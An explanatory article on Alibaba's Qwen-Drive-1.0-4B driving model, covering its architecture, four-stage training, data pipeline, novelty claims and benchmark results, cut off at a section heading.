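# Qwen-Drive-1.0: Alibaba's open model for understanding driving scenes and planning a vehicle's path

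## What Alibaba released and the ideas needed to follow it

Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B is an AI model for autonomous driving. It can use images from a car's cameras to answer questions about the traffic, reconstruct the road and the objects on it in three dimensions, and plan where the car should go over the next five seconds. Alibaba's Qwen team, which builds the Chinese company's general-purpose AI models, developed it with Huazhong University of Science and Technology and released it in early September 2026.

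In *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, Zhou, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe how they built and tested the model. Their technical report is the main source on it, and the results come from the team's own tests. The subtitle calls the model an initial step towards a foundation model for driving, meaning a broadly trained model that others can adapt to their own vehicles and tasks.

### The release and its relatives

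The report came out around 31 August 2026, before the model's weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Nobody else can run the model without them. The report linked to the weights, but the link did not work. A reader pointed this out on the page for *Qwen-Drive-1.0* at Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, and got the reply "Will be made available today".

The weights followed in the first week of September, but the exact day is unclear. Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026), in *阿里千问开源 Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B*, reported on the Chinese news site DoNews that Alibaba had opened the model "this week". The report appeared at 6:20 a.m. on Monday 7 September, so "this week" most likely refers to the week just ended.

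TechNode, an English-language outlet on Chinese technology, reported that the team released the weights, code and demo data under the Apache 2.0 licence. The release includes two versions of the planning component, one trained only to imitate recorded drives and the other trained further with rewards. The demo data contain four planning scenes and six frames for 3D perception, according to a copy of the model card that the Hugging Face user TechnoBaptist posted in *Qwen Drive 1.0 4B*. That is enough to see the model work but far too little to check its scores.

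Alibaba has other models for machines that act in the physical world, including Qwen-VLA and the Qwen-Robot series of June 2026. Gasgoo's *Alibaba Launches Qwen-Robot Series Embodied AI Large Models* describes Qwen-RobotManip, which turns plain-language instructions into movements of a robotic arm, and Qwen-RobotNav, which helps mobile robots such as factory carts navigate. Another model, Qwen-RobotWorld, simulates a robot's surroundings so that the robot can predict how they will change.

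Qwen models are also used in cars for tasks other than steering. Alibaba Cloud describes a Qwen assistant in the cabin of the Hongqi HS6 PHEV, a plug-in hybrid, that interprets vague voice commands and plans multi-step errands.

By December 2026, Alibaba had launched a newer generation of its general models. It launched Qwen4-Max in November but kept the weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). In early December it opened the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*). Qwen-Drive is still based on the older Qwen3.5-4B, and no later version of Qwen-Drive seems to have appeared.

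### Modules, end-to-end networks and vision-language-action models

Engineers long divided the task of driving among separate programs in a modular pipeline. Perception finds the cars, people and lane markings around the vehicle. Prediction estimates where each road user will go next, planning chooses a path among them, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Because the programs are separate, an engineer can check after a bad manoeuvre whether perception missed a pedestrian or planning failed to account for them.

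Its weakness is in the handoff between programs, because each one passes on only what the agreed format has room for. If perception outputs a box with the label "pedestrian", a position and a speed, planning has no way to recover the fact that the man is waving the car through. Mistakes are passed on too, since planning has to treat a wrong box as correct.

An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one trained network that runs from the camera images to the path. The network may still have recognisable stages. UniAD, which Hu and colleagues published in 2023, keeps perception and prediction as parts of the network but trains them to improve the final plan. Such a system learns what information to pass between stages, which engineers used to decide by hand. However, a bad plan becomes harder to trace to a cause. The network also learns mainly from recorded drives, which may not include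 rare events such as a mattress on the motorway.

The vision-language-action approach tries to fill that gap by starting with a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Before any training on driving, the VLM has learned from a huge range of pictures and writing, which probably included mattresses, flooded streets and police officers' gestures. Developers then train it to produce actions as well.

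DriveMA-2B is a compact example, built on Qwen's smaller VLM Qwen3.5-2B. zwc2003 explains in *DriveMA 2B* that the model works in two turns. It first takes several camera views and the vehicle's state and predicts a brief driving decision. It then uses that decision to generate waypoints, the future positions that make up the path.

Zhou and colleagues claim only that broad pretraining can support reasoning in rare situations. Whether it does so in a particular car depends on how much of the general knowledge survives the driving training and affects the planned path. Their model covers the old pipeline only through the planning stage. It outputs a path, which a separate controller would still have to turn into movements of the wheel and pedals.

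### Why the team wanted a different design

Many recent driving models are built by training a VLM further on questions and answers about traffic. The team objects to relying on this method for two reasons.

One problem with training a model on text answers is that they can leave out precise distances. Suppose the question is whether there is a cyclist on the right, and the correct answer is "Yes, just beyond the parked van". That answer is correct whether the cyclist is six metres away or sixteen. A model can therefore score perfectly in training without learning to judge distance precisely, and can then describe scenes fluently while getting their layout wrong. Text answers also give developers little to measure, whereas they can check a predicted 3D box against the object's actual position.

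This argument is about what the training requires, and it leaves open what a model might learn anyway. The team has some evidence on that point. It froze the general Qwen3.5-4B and trained only a new module to read 3D structure from the model's internal features. The module did clearly worse than when the VLM was trained along with it, so the 3D structure was not readily available in the general model. But the comparison did not include a VLM trained on driving text alone, which is the case the objection concerns.

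The other objection is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights, so heavy training on a narrow subject can overwrite the rest. A driving model could lose the general knowledge that was the reason for starting from a VLM, and it needs that knowledge because no dataset contains every situation a car will meet.

Carmakers are moving towards a single computer for cabin and driving functions, and Zhou and colleagues want one model to serve both. A model that can plan a lane change but can no longer hold a conversation would need a second model beside it, which would require more computing power.

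The team therefore leaves the VLM's architecture (its layers and the connections between them) unchanged. It adds a module that makes the model's 3D information visible and measurable, and it mixes general material into the driving training to limit forgetting.

The team presents Qwen-Drive-1.0 as the first model, as far as it knows, to combine 3D perception, question answering and planning within a single pretrained VLM. The "single VLM" condition is important to this claim because UniDriveVLA, another 2026 model and one the team compared against in its tests, also covers perception, understanding and planning, but uses a separate expert network for each.

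### The parts and the order of their training

Qwen-Drive is built on Qwen3.5-4B, a VLM with roughly four billion parameters, or adjustable weights. A vision encoder converts each camera picture into tokens, the units that the VLM processes. The VLM combines these with the text of the prompt and can write an answer. Two added modules use what this shared part computes. The perception head takes features from the vision encoder and from the far end of the VLM and arranges them in a bird's-eye view (BEV), a layout of the surroundings on the ground plane as seen from above. From this it produces 3D boxes around objects, a map of the road surface and its markings, and an occupancy grid, which labels each small cell of space with what fills it or as empty. The Planning Expert, which has about 1.1 billion parameters of its own, reads intermediate results that the VLM has stored while processing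 the scene. It generates a trajectory for the ego vehicle, the car that the model is driving, as 50 waypoints a tenth of a second apart, each with a position and a heading. It does this by flow matching, which trains a generator to turn random noise into a finished sample, here a path, in small steps. The VLM can also write a short planning reasoning beforehand, stating the next driving decision and its cause, and the Planning Expert then receives this text as a further input.

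Training went through four stages:

1. The team froze the vision encoder and the VLM and trained only the new perception head on scenes with 3D labels.
2. It then trained the perception head, the vision encoder and the VLM together, on 3D labels as well as on driving and general-purpose examples with text answers.
3. With the vision encoder and the VLM frozen again, it trained the Planning Expert to reproduce recorded trajectories, which gave the version called Qwen-Drive-1.0-SFT (for supervised fine-tuning).
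4. Finally it refined the Planning Expert alone by reinforcement learning, with rewards for qualities such as safety, progress and agreement with human ratings, which gave Qwen-Drive-1.0-RL.

The model card describes the VLM's architecture as "entirely untouched", but the second stage changed the weights, so this is no longer the VLM that Alibaba released as Qwen3.5-4B. After that stage the VLM stays fixed, which lets the two planners share it and lets a user switch between them without altering how the model answers questions.

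The Planning Expert does not receive the 3D picture, whereas the planner in a modular pipeline would. The boxes, the grid and the map are outputs on a side branch. The perception head uses the full ring of cameras at one instant, while the planner uses three forward-facing views at four moments. A display could therefore, in principle, show a correctly detected cyclist and a planned path that runs through him.

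Any benefit the planner gets from the 3D training is indirect, through the shared weights that the second stage adjusted. In the team's comparison, the version with 3D training planned slightly better, but Zhou and colleagues say this does not establish that the 3D training caused the improvement.

### Open-loop, pseudo-closed-loop and closed-loop tests

Planning scores for driving models come from quite different kinds of test, as an ordinary street scene can show. A delivery van is stopped half on the pavement in a narrow street, and a cyclist is coming the other way. A human driver, with the cameras recording, slows down, lets the cyclist through and then goes around the van.

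An open-loop test gives the model the pictures up to a certain moment, asks for a path and compares it with what the human did. The model's path is never driven. The test needs few resources and is repeatable, but distance from a recording is a crude measure of driving. A plan to wait a little longer behind the van may be safe and still count as a large error, while a plan that differs from the human's by only 30 centimetres scores well even if it would knock off the van's wing mirror.

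The team used two open-loop benchmarks. PAI-AV, from the chip company NVIDIA, measures how far the planned path is from the recorded one. WOD-E2E, from the robotaxi company Waymo, adds human ratings of several possible paths for each scene, so a sensible alternative to the recorded path can also score well.

In a pseudo-closed-loop test, such as the report's NAVSIM benchmark, a simulator moves the car along the planned path and checks whether it hits something, leaves the road or makes too little progress. Contact involving the wing mirror would now count. But the model plans only once and can't correct itself, and the cyclist repeats his recorded ride, so he won't brake or swerve in response if the car edges into his way.

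In a closed-loop test, the car moves a short distance, the simulator generates what its cameras would show from the new position, the model plans again, and the cycle repeats. If the car has drifted towards the van, the next image shows the van closer than it ever was in the recording, and the model has to recover from a position the human driver was never in. This kind of test can reveal small errors adding up, which the other tests cannot. The team ran 916 such scenarios in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator.

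Qwen-Drive's ranking against other models depends on the test. The RL model has the highest NAVSIM score in the team's comparison, but in AlpaSim it scores below both versions of Alpamayo, an NVIDIA driving model about twice its size. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating the NAVSIM score as a direct proxy for the quality of interactive driving. AlpaSim comes closer to measuring that quality, but it is also a simulation, and none of the four benchmarks tests the model in a real car.

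## How the shared vision-language model reads the road and was trained on driving

### From camera images to labelled tokens

The vision encoder divides a camera picture into patches and turns each patch into one token, a long list of numbers. *UniDriveVLA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the patch size for Qwen3-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3.5, as 32 × 32 pixels. A picture of 960 × 544 pixels therefore becomes 30 × 17 patches, or 510 tokens. Qwen3.5-4B probably uses the same patch size, since the 896 × 512 pictures that the Qwen-Drive team uses for 3D perception also divide evenly by 32.

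Patches of this size are coarse for distant objects. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* lists the camera's optics for one example. If that camera's image is scaled down to 720 lines, an adult 1.7 metres tall is one patch tall at about 33 metres and smaller beyond that. For planning, the team keeps the current images at 720 lines but shrinks earlier ones to 320, which cuts their tokens to about a fifth. In those earlier images, the same adult is one patch tall at about 15 metres. The team accepts this loss to keep the most detail in the current view while still giving the model some history.

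Image tokens don't identify which camera took an image or when, so the team adds this information as text. Each image gets a tag for one of eight directions, such as FRONT VIEW or BACK LEFT VIEW, and a frame number. The team omits the direction when there is only one camera, and the frame number when there is only one moment. The tags use ordinary vocabulary that Qwen3.5 already knew, because new special tokens would have had no learned meaning at first and would have required a change to the model.

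The VLM processes the images as one long sequence, so the team also has to choose their order. For questions, it lists all views from one moment before moving to the next moment. For planning, it lists all images from one camera before moving to the next camera. This places successive front images next to each other, so a pedestrian stepping off the kerb appears as a change from one image to the next. The team wants the model to pick up such changes because they matter for control. It doesn't explain the order it uses for questions, but a likely reason is that many questions concern a single moment and require the model to relate several cameras, for example to tell whether two views show the same van.

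The two orders are identical when there is only one camera or one moment. Only 4.4% of the team's filtered public question data combine several cameras with several moments, so the order rarely matters there, but it matters for every planning example because each has three views at four moments. The team cites work on robotic manipulation to support its choice but reports no comparison of the two orders. Placing related images close together may help this VLM in particular, because some of its layers use linear attention, which compresses earlier tokens into a running summary instead of keeping each one available.

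### The training objective for text

The VLM learns to answer by predicting the next token, as language models generally do. If *x* is the prompt with its images and *y*₁ to *y*<sub>T</sub> are the tokens of the correct answer, training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ntp}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the correct answer so far. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens. A correct token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

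The same formula is used for a question about a traffic light, a chart from the general-purpose data and a path written out in digits. It suits the digits poorly, because if the right digit is 5, a confident 4 gets the same penalty as an equally confident 9, although the 4 would put the car much closer to the right place. *MindVLA-U1* (2026), which presents another driving model with a shared VLM, argues that driving needs centimetre-level control, so a model should output actions as continuous values. Qwen-Drive's Planning Expert does this, but its VLM can also write a path as text.

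### A path through an intersection, written as text

In an example in the appendix of *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, the car is following another vehicle towards an intersection with traffic lights. The prompt contains four images from each camera, taken half a second apart, along with the car's position and heading at those four moments and the command GO STRAIGHT. Positions are in metres from where the car is now. The VLM's task is to write one sentence about the next driving decision, followed by eight waypoints at half-second intervals.

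The model wrote "Follow the lead vehicle through the intersection under the green traffic light," and then the eight waypoints. The table gives the past positions and three of the planned ones, with speeds calculated from the distance between neighbouring points.

| Time | Position along the road (m) | Average speed over the preceding half-second (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 s | −15.65 | – |
| −1.0 s | −10.38 | 10.5 |
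| −0.5 s | −5.16 | 10.4 |
| now | 0.00 | 10.3 |
| +0.5 s | 5.09 | 10.2 |
| +2.0 s | 20.03 | 9.9 |
| +4.0 s | 39.24 | 9.4 |

The car covered 5.16 metres in the last half-second before the plan, or about 10.3 m/s (37 km/h). In the last half-second of the plan, it covers 4.72 metres, or about 9.4 m/s (34 km/h). Its planned sideways movement never exceeds 4 centimetres. The model therefore plans to drive straight on while slowing very gently, and the team reports that this path closely tracks the recorded one.

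But the car was already slowing at nearly the same rate. Each half-second step in its history is about 6 centimetres shorter than the one before. Continuing that pattern for four seconds, without the images, puts the car 39.20 metres ahead, and the model's last waypoint is at 39.24 metres. The path could therefore have come from the four past positions alone. The sentence must draw on the images, since the rest of the prompt doesn't mention a lead vehicle or a green light. A scene in which the past motion is misleading, such as one where the light has just turned red, would better test whether the images affect the path.

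The written path is also sparser than the Planning Expert's, with eight points over four seconds instead of 50 over five. The planning scores in later sections are for the Planning Expert.

### Public driving data and what the filter can catch

To teach the VLM about traffic, the team collected 24 public datasets of driving questions, descriptions and explanations. They include DRAMA, on identifying risks, ROADWork, on construction zones, and Talk2Car, which contains spoken-style commands to a car. The team also evaluated the model on tests from three of the 24, LingoQA, SURDS and WaymoQA. It trained the model only on the training portions, so the test questions should be new to the model, though their style is familiar.

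The datasets came in different formats, and templates or automated pipelines had produced many of the answers. The team had another Qwen model, Qwen3.5-Plus, rewrite every prompt and response as a conversation in a common style. It turned most multiple-choice questions into open ones but kept some so that Qwen-Drive would still learn to choose from a list. The team also rescaled all image box coordinates to a range of 0 to 1,000, added the view and frame tags, and changed camera references in the text to match.

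Because rewriting can introduce errors, the team used a third model, Qwen3.5-Flash, to check each rewritten response against the original annotation. They kept only the responses it classified as consistent, which left 3.09 million of the 5.53 million samples (55.9%).

The filter uses the original annotation as its reference, so it can't validate the annotation itself, even though the team's stated reason for the filter is that rewriting doesn't do this. If an annotation mentions two pedestrians on the left, the filter can catch a rewrite that puts them on the right or adds a dog. But if the picture shows three pedestrians, a rewrite that repeats the annotator's mistake passes, and one that corrects the number to three would probably fail.

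The team reports no human check of the filter and no breakdown of the 2.44 million rejected samples, so it is unclear whether Plus often changed the meaning or Flash was too strict. Both are Qwen models, so they may also misread some phrases in the same way, and the comparison would miss those errors.

An answer from UniDriveVLA, reproduced in the team's appendix, suggests how flaws in such data can reach a finished model. Asked for the distance between two parked cars, UniDriveVLA answered 15 metres and added that the images supported "the original GPT answer". The prompt contained no such answer, and the true distance was 22.93 metres. The phrase probably came from training text that an earlier model had written or checked. If it was already in a source annotation, a consistency filter would not be expected to remove it.

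Of the public samples that Qwen-Drive's filter kept, 61.6% show several cameras at one moment and 20.1% show a single image. Another 10.1% follow one camera over time, 4.4% combine several cameras and moments, and 3.7% are videos. Most of the samples therefore don't show how a scene changes, which planning depends on.

### How the team made explanations for recorded manoeuvres

The team built three more datasets for skills that the public ones don't cover well. One trains the VLM to write out its reasoning when planning. The team modelled the format on the Chain-of-Causation traces of NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, which list the things in the scene that motivate a decision and describe how they affect it.

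Recorded drives show what a driver did but not why. The team took drives from NAVSIM, Waymo and PAI-AV and produced the explanations in several steps:

1. A rule-based classifier looked at the recorded future path and labelled the manoeuvre, with one part for speed and one for sideways movement.
2. Qwen3.7-Plus received this label with the camera images, the past path and the navigation instruction, and wrote an explanation.
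3. Other models audited the explanation by answering classification questions, and a program combined their answers into a decision to accept or reject it.

The audit checks whether the stated manoeuvre matches the recorded path and what causal role each cited factor plays. It also rejects explanations that reveal the future, because the model writing them is given a label showing what the car went on to do, information a model would not have while driving.

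For example, a car might slow behind a parked van while a cyclist comes the other way. "Slow down because a cyclist is using the gap beside the van" relies only on what the cameras show now. "Slow down, then pass once the cyclist has gone" may match the recording, but it includes events that haven't happened yet. Training on the second sentence would train the VLM to output guesses about the future as facts.

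The audit cannot recover the driver's actual reason. If the driver slowed to read a street sign while a cyclist was nearby, Qwen3.7-Plus would probably cite the cyclist, and the explanation could pass every check. The accepted texts are best understood as plausible explanations for known manoeuvres. They can teach the VLM which causes usually go with which decisions, but they are weak evidence of why any particular driver acted.

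Qwen3.5-Flash also rated how rare each scene was, and the team sampled rare scenes more often. The team used each accepted explanation in two formats, the text alone and the text followed by the future path. The intersection example is in the second format. The explanations are also used later as extra input for 685,000 of the 2.83 million samples that train the Planning Expert.

### Camera puzzles and Chinese roads

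In the second set, the team shuffled the pictures from the cameras around the car and removed their direction tags. The VLM has to find the front view and then put the others in clockwise order. Six pictures can be arranged in 720 ways, so guessing rarely works, but the model can use clues such as a building that continues from one picture into the next. A model that always had the tags could learn to answer questions without working out how the views fit together. The task needs no human labelling because the team already knows where each camera points.

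The third set contains 30,000 examples from the team's own recordings of roads in China. In some, the VLM has to locate traffic lights. In others, the prompt gives the camera's position and orientation, and the VLM has to write 3D boxes around objects as text.

These 3D examples are an exception to the team's objection that text answers don't force a model to learn distances, because the answer is a box with coordinates in metres. Next-token prediction is still a clumsy way to teach such numbers, for the reason given above, and 30,000 examples are a small part of the data. The team relied on the perception head for most of the 3D training.

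### Stage 2, where the VLM learns to drive

Stage 2 trains the perception head, vision encoder and VLM together. It applies losses for boxes, occupancy and road maps to scenes with 3D labels, and the next-token loss to examples with text answers.

The team had more filtered public data than it could use in this stage, so it sampled about 20% of each dataset, keeping the balance of tasks and question types. It added its own driving data, general-purpose images with text, and the 3D scenes, for a total of 1.54 million examples. It then repeated some groups more often than others.

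| Kind of example | Approximate number before repetition | Share before repetition | Share after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D perception | 149,000 | 9.7% | 12.7% |
| General-purpose images and text | 400,000 | 26.0% | 31.0% |
| Driving images and text | 990,000 | 64.3% | 56.3% |

A fifth of the public data is about 620,000 examples, which leaves roughly 370,000 driving examples that the team made. Only 30,000 of those are the Chinese road scenes, so most must be planning explanations and camera puzzles. That is a large share for data that one company's models largely generated and checked.

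The team says it trained on the image-and-text examples two to three times and on the perception examples more often. This fits the data shares, which imply that if the team trained on the driving texts twice, it trained on the general examples about 2.7 times and the 3D scenes about three times. Repeating the 3D scenes more often gives the perception head more updates, and the larger general share should help limit forgetting. Li and colleagues used a much larger share of general material, 70%, in the first stage of training UniDriveVLA.

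Every batch in Stage 2 contains both 3D scenes and text examples. Text examples don't use the perception head, which is a problem when many machines train in parallel and must all run the same calculations. For these examples, the team feeds the head placeholder inputs and excludes its output from the loss.

The perception head also has a learning rate 20 times that of the VLM. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. The head can take large steps because it has a lot to learn and little earlier training to overwrite. Smaller steps in the VLM make the driving data less likely to overwrite what Qwen3.5 had already learned.

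Results from Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of joint training can make a model worse at answering questions. They compared a version of UniDriveVLA that processed language and perception tokens with the same weights to one that used separate weights for each. The shared-weight version averaged 31.1 on general questions and 50.8 on driving questions, compared with 45.5 and 54.9 for the other version. The quality of 3D detection hardly differed. In the deeper layers of the shared-weight version, the two kinds of token had become almost identical, which Li and colleagues interpret as perception interfering with language.

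Qwen-Drive also trains one set of VLM weights on both, but the team found that adding the 3D scenes to Stage 2 changed each of its language averages by less than a point. The difference may come from where perception takes place. In the shared version of UniDriveVLA, the tokens that represent objects and lanes pass through the language model's layers. In Qwen-Drive, those tokens exist only in the perception head, and the VLM processes only images and text. Neither team tested the other's design in this comparison, so this explanation remains a guess.

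### The claim to be first

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* claims novelty in its introduction for bringing the tasks together "within a single pretrained VLM". Its list of contributions bases the claim on leaving the VLM's architecture unchanged. Both versions include the qualifier "to our knowledge". The model card omits it and says that the model unifies perception and question answering "at the pretraining stage".

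The conditions are necessary because earlier models had already combined 3D perception, question answering and planning. UniDriveVLA did so in April 2026, almost five months before Qwen-Drive. Its developers include Xiaomi's car division and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, which also took part in Qwen-Drive. UniDriveVLA starts from Qwen3-VL, and its 3D output includes boxes, road maps and occupancy.

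For planning, Qwen-Drive's design is closer to UniDriveVLA's than the "single VLM" claim suggests. UniDriveVLA fails that condition because it has separate experts, which exchange information through attention, the operation by which tokens draw on one another. Qwen-Drive's planner also has its own weights and uses attention to draw on what the VLM has computed, although the VLM does not use anything the planner computes.

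UniDriveVLA and Qwen-Drive differ more in perception. UniDriveVLA's action expert can use its perception expert's output, but Qwen-Drive's planner never receives the boxes or the map. In this respect, UniDriveVLA is more unified, if "unified" means that the tasks inform one another.

The evidence for keeping general abilities, which the Qwen team lists as a requirement for a driving foundation model, is stronger for Qwen-Drive than for UniDriveVLA. Li and colleagues report that the finished UniDriveVLA scored 43.3 on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, against 63.0 for Qwen3-VL. On RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, it scored 49.9 against 69.0. Much of this loss may have come late in training. The Qwen team tested an earlier UniDriveVLA checkpoint, from after its question-answering stage, and measured 64.07 and 68.10 on the same two tests. The test settings may differ,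 but that alone is unlikely to explain gaps of about 20 points.

*OpenDriveVLA* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that covers all three tasks. A separate visual module learns to detect and track road users and to map the road. It passes tokens for the scene, the road users and the map to a Qwen2.5 language model, which answers questions and writes waypoints as text. The language model depends on this added module for visual information, so the system does not meet the condition of an unchanged VLM. *DrivePI* (2025), built around a small Qwen2.5 model, also combines spatial understanding, occupancy and planning in one model, but it needs laser-scanner data as well as camera images.

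*Percept-WAM* (2025) most strongly challenges the wording in the introduction. It adds 2D and 3D perception to a pretrained VLM as a basis for reasoning and planning, with the stated aim of preserving general abilities. The paper describes the model as working "within a single VLM", which is almost the same phrase as the introduction's. However, the model adds new families of tokens and a prediction head, so Qwen-Drive still differs in keeping the architecture unchanged. An earlier driving model, EMMA (2024), already combined some of these tasks, performing detection and planning jointly within a single VLM, according to *ExploreVLA* (2026).

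Other teams make similar claims with different conditions. *MindVLA-U1* calls its model the "first unified shared VLA architecture" for driving, in which one VLM handles both scene understanding and continuous action. The claim does not include explicit 3D perception.

The model card uses the phrase "at the pretraining stage" loosely. Qwen3.5-4B had finished its general pretraining before the team began, and the team combined perception and question answering only in Stage 2, which its report calls joint training.

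Qwen-Drive can reasonably make a narrower claim to be the first model that adds explicit 3D perception and a planner to a VLM without changing the VLM's architecture, and still uses that VLM to answer questions. Even this depends on whether the added modules count as part of the VLM. Its architecture is unchanged only if they don't, yet the introduction places the tasks they perform inside the VLM.

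## How well it answers questions about driving, and what general ability it kept

The team tested the SFT version's VLM on seven sets of driving questions and fourteen general benchmarks. The RL version uses the same VLM, so the results should hold for it too. The team also ran the tests on Qwen3.5-4B, and comparing the scores shows what the driving training changed.

### What the driving tests ask and how they are marked

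The team chose five public driving tests and added two of its own. It passed over many other existing tests because it found flaws in them. Some have reference answers that can't be worked out from the pictures. Some reward wording that resembles the reference, so a model can do well by learning a dataset's style. Others require answers that are too detailed, such as an exact count of pedestrians, or too vague, such as a general description.

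Marcu, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 500 questions about 100 four-second driving clips for *LingoQA*, with two human answers to each question. One question asks how many parked vehicles are visible. The right answer is none, because the vehicles in view have only stopped in traffic. Qwen-Drive answered correctly, while Qwen3.5-4B counted a bus and a truck. Models answer in free text, so a judge must decide whether their answers are right. The official judge, Lingo-Judge, is a small text classifier that doesn't use the video. It compares the model's answer with each human answer and keeps the higher estimate of correctness. The Qwen team replaced it with a language model, Qwen-Plus.

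Ego3D-Bench has more than 8,600 questions that require a model to combine several camera views. Gholami, Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes*, ask, for example, which of two objects is nearer, or how long the car would take to reach one at a given speed. Most questions are multiple choice. Some ask for a distance in metres, and for these the score is the root mean square error (RMSE):

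$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{d}_i - d_i)^2}$$

Here *d̂*<sub>i</sub> is the model's answer to question *i*, *d*<sub>i</sub> is the true distance and *N* is the number of questions. Because the errors are squared, large ones affect the RMSE most. If 24 answers are exact and a 25th is 40 metres off, the RMSE is 8 metres.

VLADBench covers a wider range of driving knowledge. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents its 12,000 questions, which cover 29 tasks, from reading road signs to judging whether a pedestrian is about to cross. Most questions have four to ten similar-looking options. The score depends on accuracy and on whether the model follows the answer format.

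*SURDS* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests six spatial skills on pictures from the nuScenes driving dataset: which way an object faces, where it is in the picture, how far away it is, how far apart two objects are, which is further left and which is in front. Most answers score one or zero, but answers about position in the picture score higher the closer they are to the object's centre.

*WaymoQA* (2025) focuses on dangerous situations seen through several cameras. People wrote its 35,000 question-and-answer pairs from 62 question templates. The Qwen team used only the still-image part and reported one score for all questions and another for those about safety.

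The team built the PAI-AV-CoC test ("CoC" stands for chain of causation) from the validation part of NVIDIA's driving dataset. The model receives camera images from four moments and the car's past positions, and must give the next driving decision and its reason in one sentence. Qwen3.5-Plus extracts the key objects and the decision from that sentence, and the overall score counts only answers that get both right. In one scene, the reference answer is to stop behind the lead vehicle at a stop sign. Qwen-Drive's answer was "Stop for the stop sign at the intersection", which the team presents as correct although it omits the lead vehicle. Alpamayo-1.5's answer was that the car was going straight at a steady speed.

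The seventh test is an in-house set of driving decisions in Chinese cities. Experts annotated it, and the model has to answer in Chinese.

### The scores

The table compares Qwen-Drive with its starting model and the best of the eleven other models. Higher is better except for the distance error.

| Test | Qwen3.5-4B | Best other model | Qwen-Drive SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingoQA | 70.40 | 72.00 (MiMo-Embodied-7B) | 77.80 |
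| Ego3D-Bench, accuracy | 62.82 | 60.41 (MiMo-Embodied-7B) | 60.98 |
| Ego3D-Bench, distance error | 13.17 m | 8.45 m (UniDriveVLA-8B) | 7.78 m |
| VLADBench | 65.38 | 58.71 (LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B) | 66.52 |
| SURDS | 52.95 | 52.25 (Gemma4-12B) | 66.13 |
| WaymoQA, safety | 62.46 | 66.54 (MiMo-Embodied-7B) | 70.70 |
| WaymoQA, all | 67.10 | 69.56 (MiMo-Embodied-7B) | 74.47 |
| **Driving average** | 63.52 | 60.32 (MiMo-Embodied-7B) | 69.43 |
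| PAI-AV-CoC, overall | 2.58 | 5.73 (Cosmos-Reason2-32B) | 41.26 |
| In-house Chinese decisions | 59.00 | 61.00 (Gemma4-12B and MiMo-Embodied-7B) | 71.00 |

The driving average covers every row above it except the distance error. MiMo-Embodied is a model for driving and robotics, Cosmos-Reason2 is NVIDIA's model for reasoning about the physical world, and Gemma4 and LLaVA-OneVision-2 are general-purpose models. The comparison includes none of the large closed models.

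Qwen-Drive leads on every row except Ego3D accuracy, where its starting model, Qwen3.5-4B, is ahead. But Qwen3.5-4B already had a higher driving average than all the specialised rivals before it was trained on any of the team's driving data. A good part of Qwen-Drive's lead over those rivals therefore comes from its starting model, and the comparison with Qwen3.5-4B is a better measure of what the training added.

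People still do much better on the two benchmarks whose developers report human scores, reaching 96.6% on LingoQA and 85.3% on the multiple-choice part of Ego3D-Bench.

### Better distances without better spatial reasoning

On Ego3D, the distance error fell by 41%, but accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by almost two points.

The model probably makes fewer wild guesses now. RMSE squares each error, so that alone can cut it sharply, even if the model is no better at working out how objects are arranged. A model can have a low distance error without being good at working out arrangement. For example, UniDriveVLA's distance error is nearly as low as Qwen-Drive's, but its accuracy is 44.11%, not far above the 37.5% that Gholami and colleagues give for chance.

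Models can also answer many of the multiple-choice questions from general knowledge. When Gholami and colleagues withheld the pictures from two leading models of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, average accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 53.8%. The Qwen team reports no such test, so it's hard to tell how much of the 60.98% depends on seeing the scene.

The appendix of *Qwen-Drive-1.0* includes Qwen-Drive's full answer to the question about two parked cars, which UniDriveVLA estimated were 15 metres apart. The question comes with pictures from seven cameras and asks how far a dark saloon in the back right view is from a beige one in the front view. The true distance is 22.93 metres.

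Qwen-Drive placed the beige car on the right side of the street, between a white SUV and a silver car, and the dark car on the opposite side, which is the left side in the back right view. It estimated that the street was 6 to 8 metres wide. It also estimated a distance of at least 10 to 15 metres along the street, based on perspective and the number of parked cars in between. It gave a total of 20 to 25 metres and a final answer of 22. Cosmos-Reason2-32B and UniDriveVLA both answered 15.

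The answer is less than a metre off, but the steps don't lead to it. The stated parts add up to 16 to 23 metres. Adding them is also the wrong calculation, because the width and length are at right angles. The straight-line distance would be about 12 to 17 metres.

The model also seems to have confused left and right. In a rear-facing camera's view, the left side of the street is on the car's right. If the model described the pictures correctly, both cars were on the same side, and the width of the street shouldn't have been included in the calculation. The distance along the street would then be nearly 23 metres. The model's estimate of that distance was too short, and including the width by mistake happened to make up for it.

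The team credits the lower error to the fairly regular spacing of things like parked cars, lane dashes and streetlights, which the model can use as a rough ruler. It doesn't credit precise geometry inside the VLM. This explanation is consistent with the model's guesses usually being plausible.

Gholami and colleagues addressed this more directly by using separate programs to locate the objects mentioned in a question and giving the VLM their estimated 3D positions as text. For InternVL3-8B, an open general-purpose model, this raised accuracy from 43.1% to 60.1% and cut the distance error from 27.2 to 8.0 metres. Qwen-Drive's perception head produces 3D boxes that could supply these positions, but the VLM doesn't receive them when it answers.

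### How much of the gain comes from familiar questions

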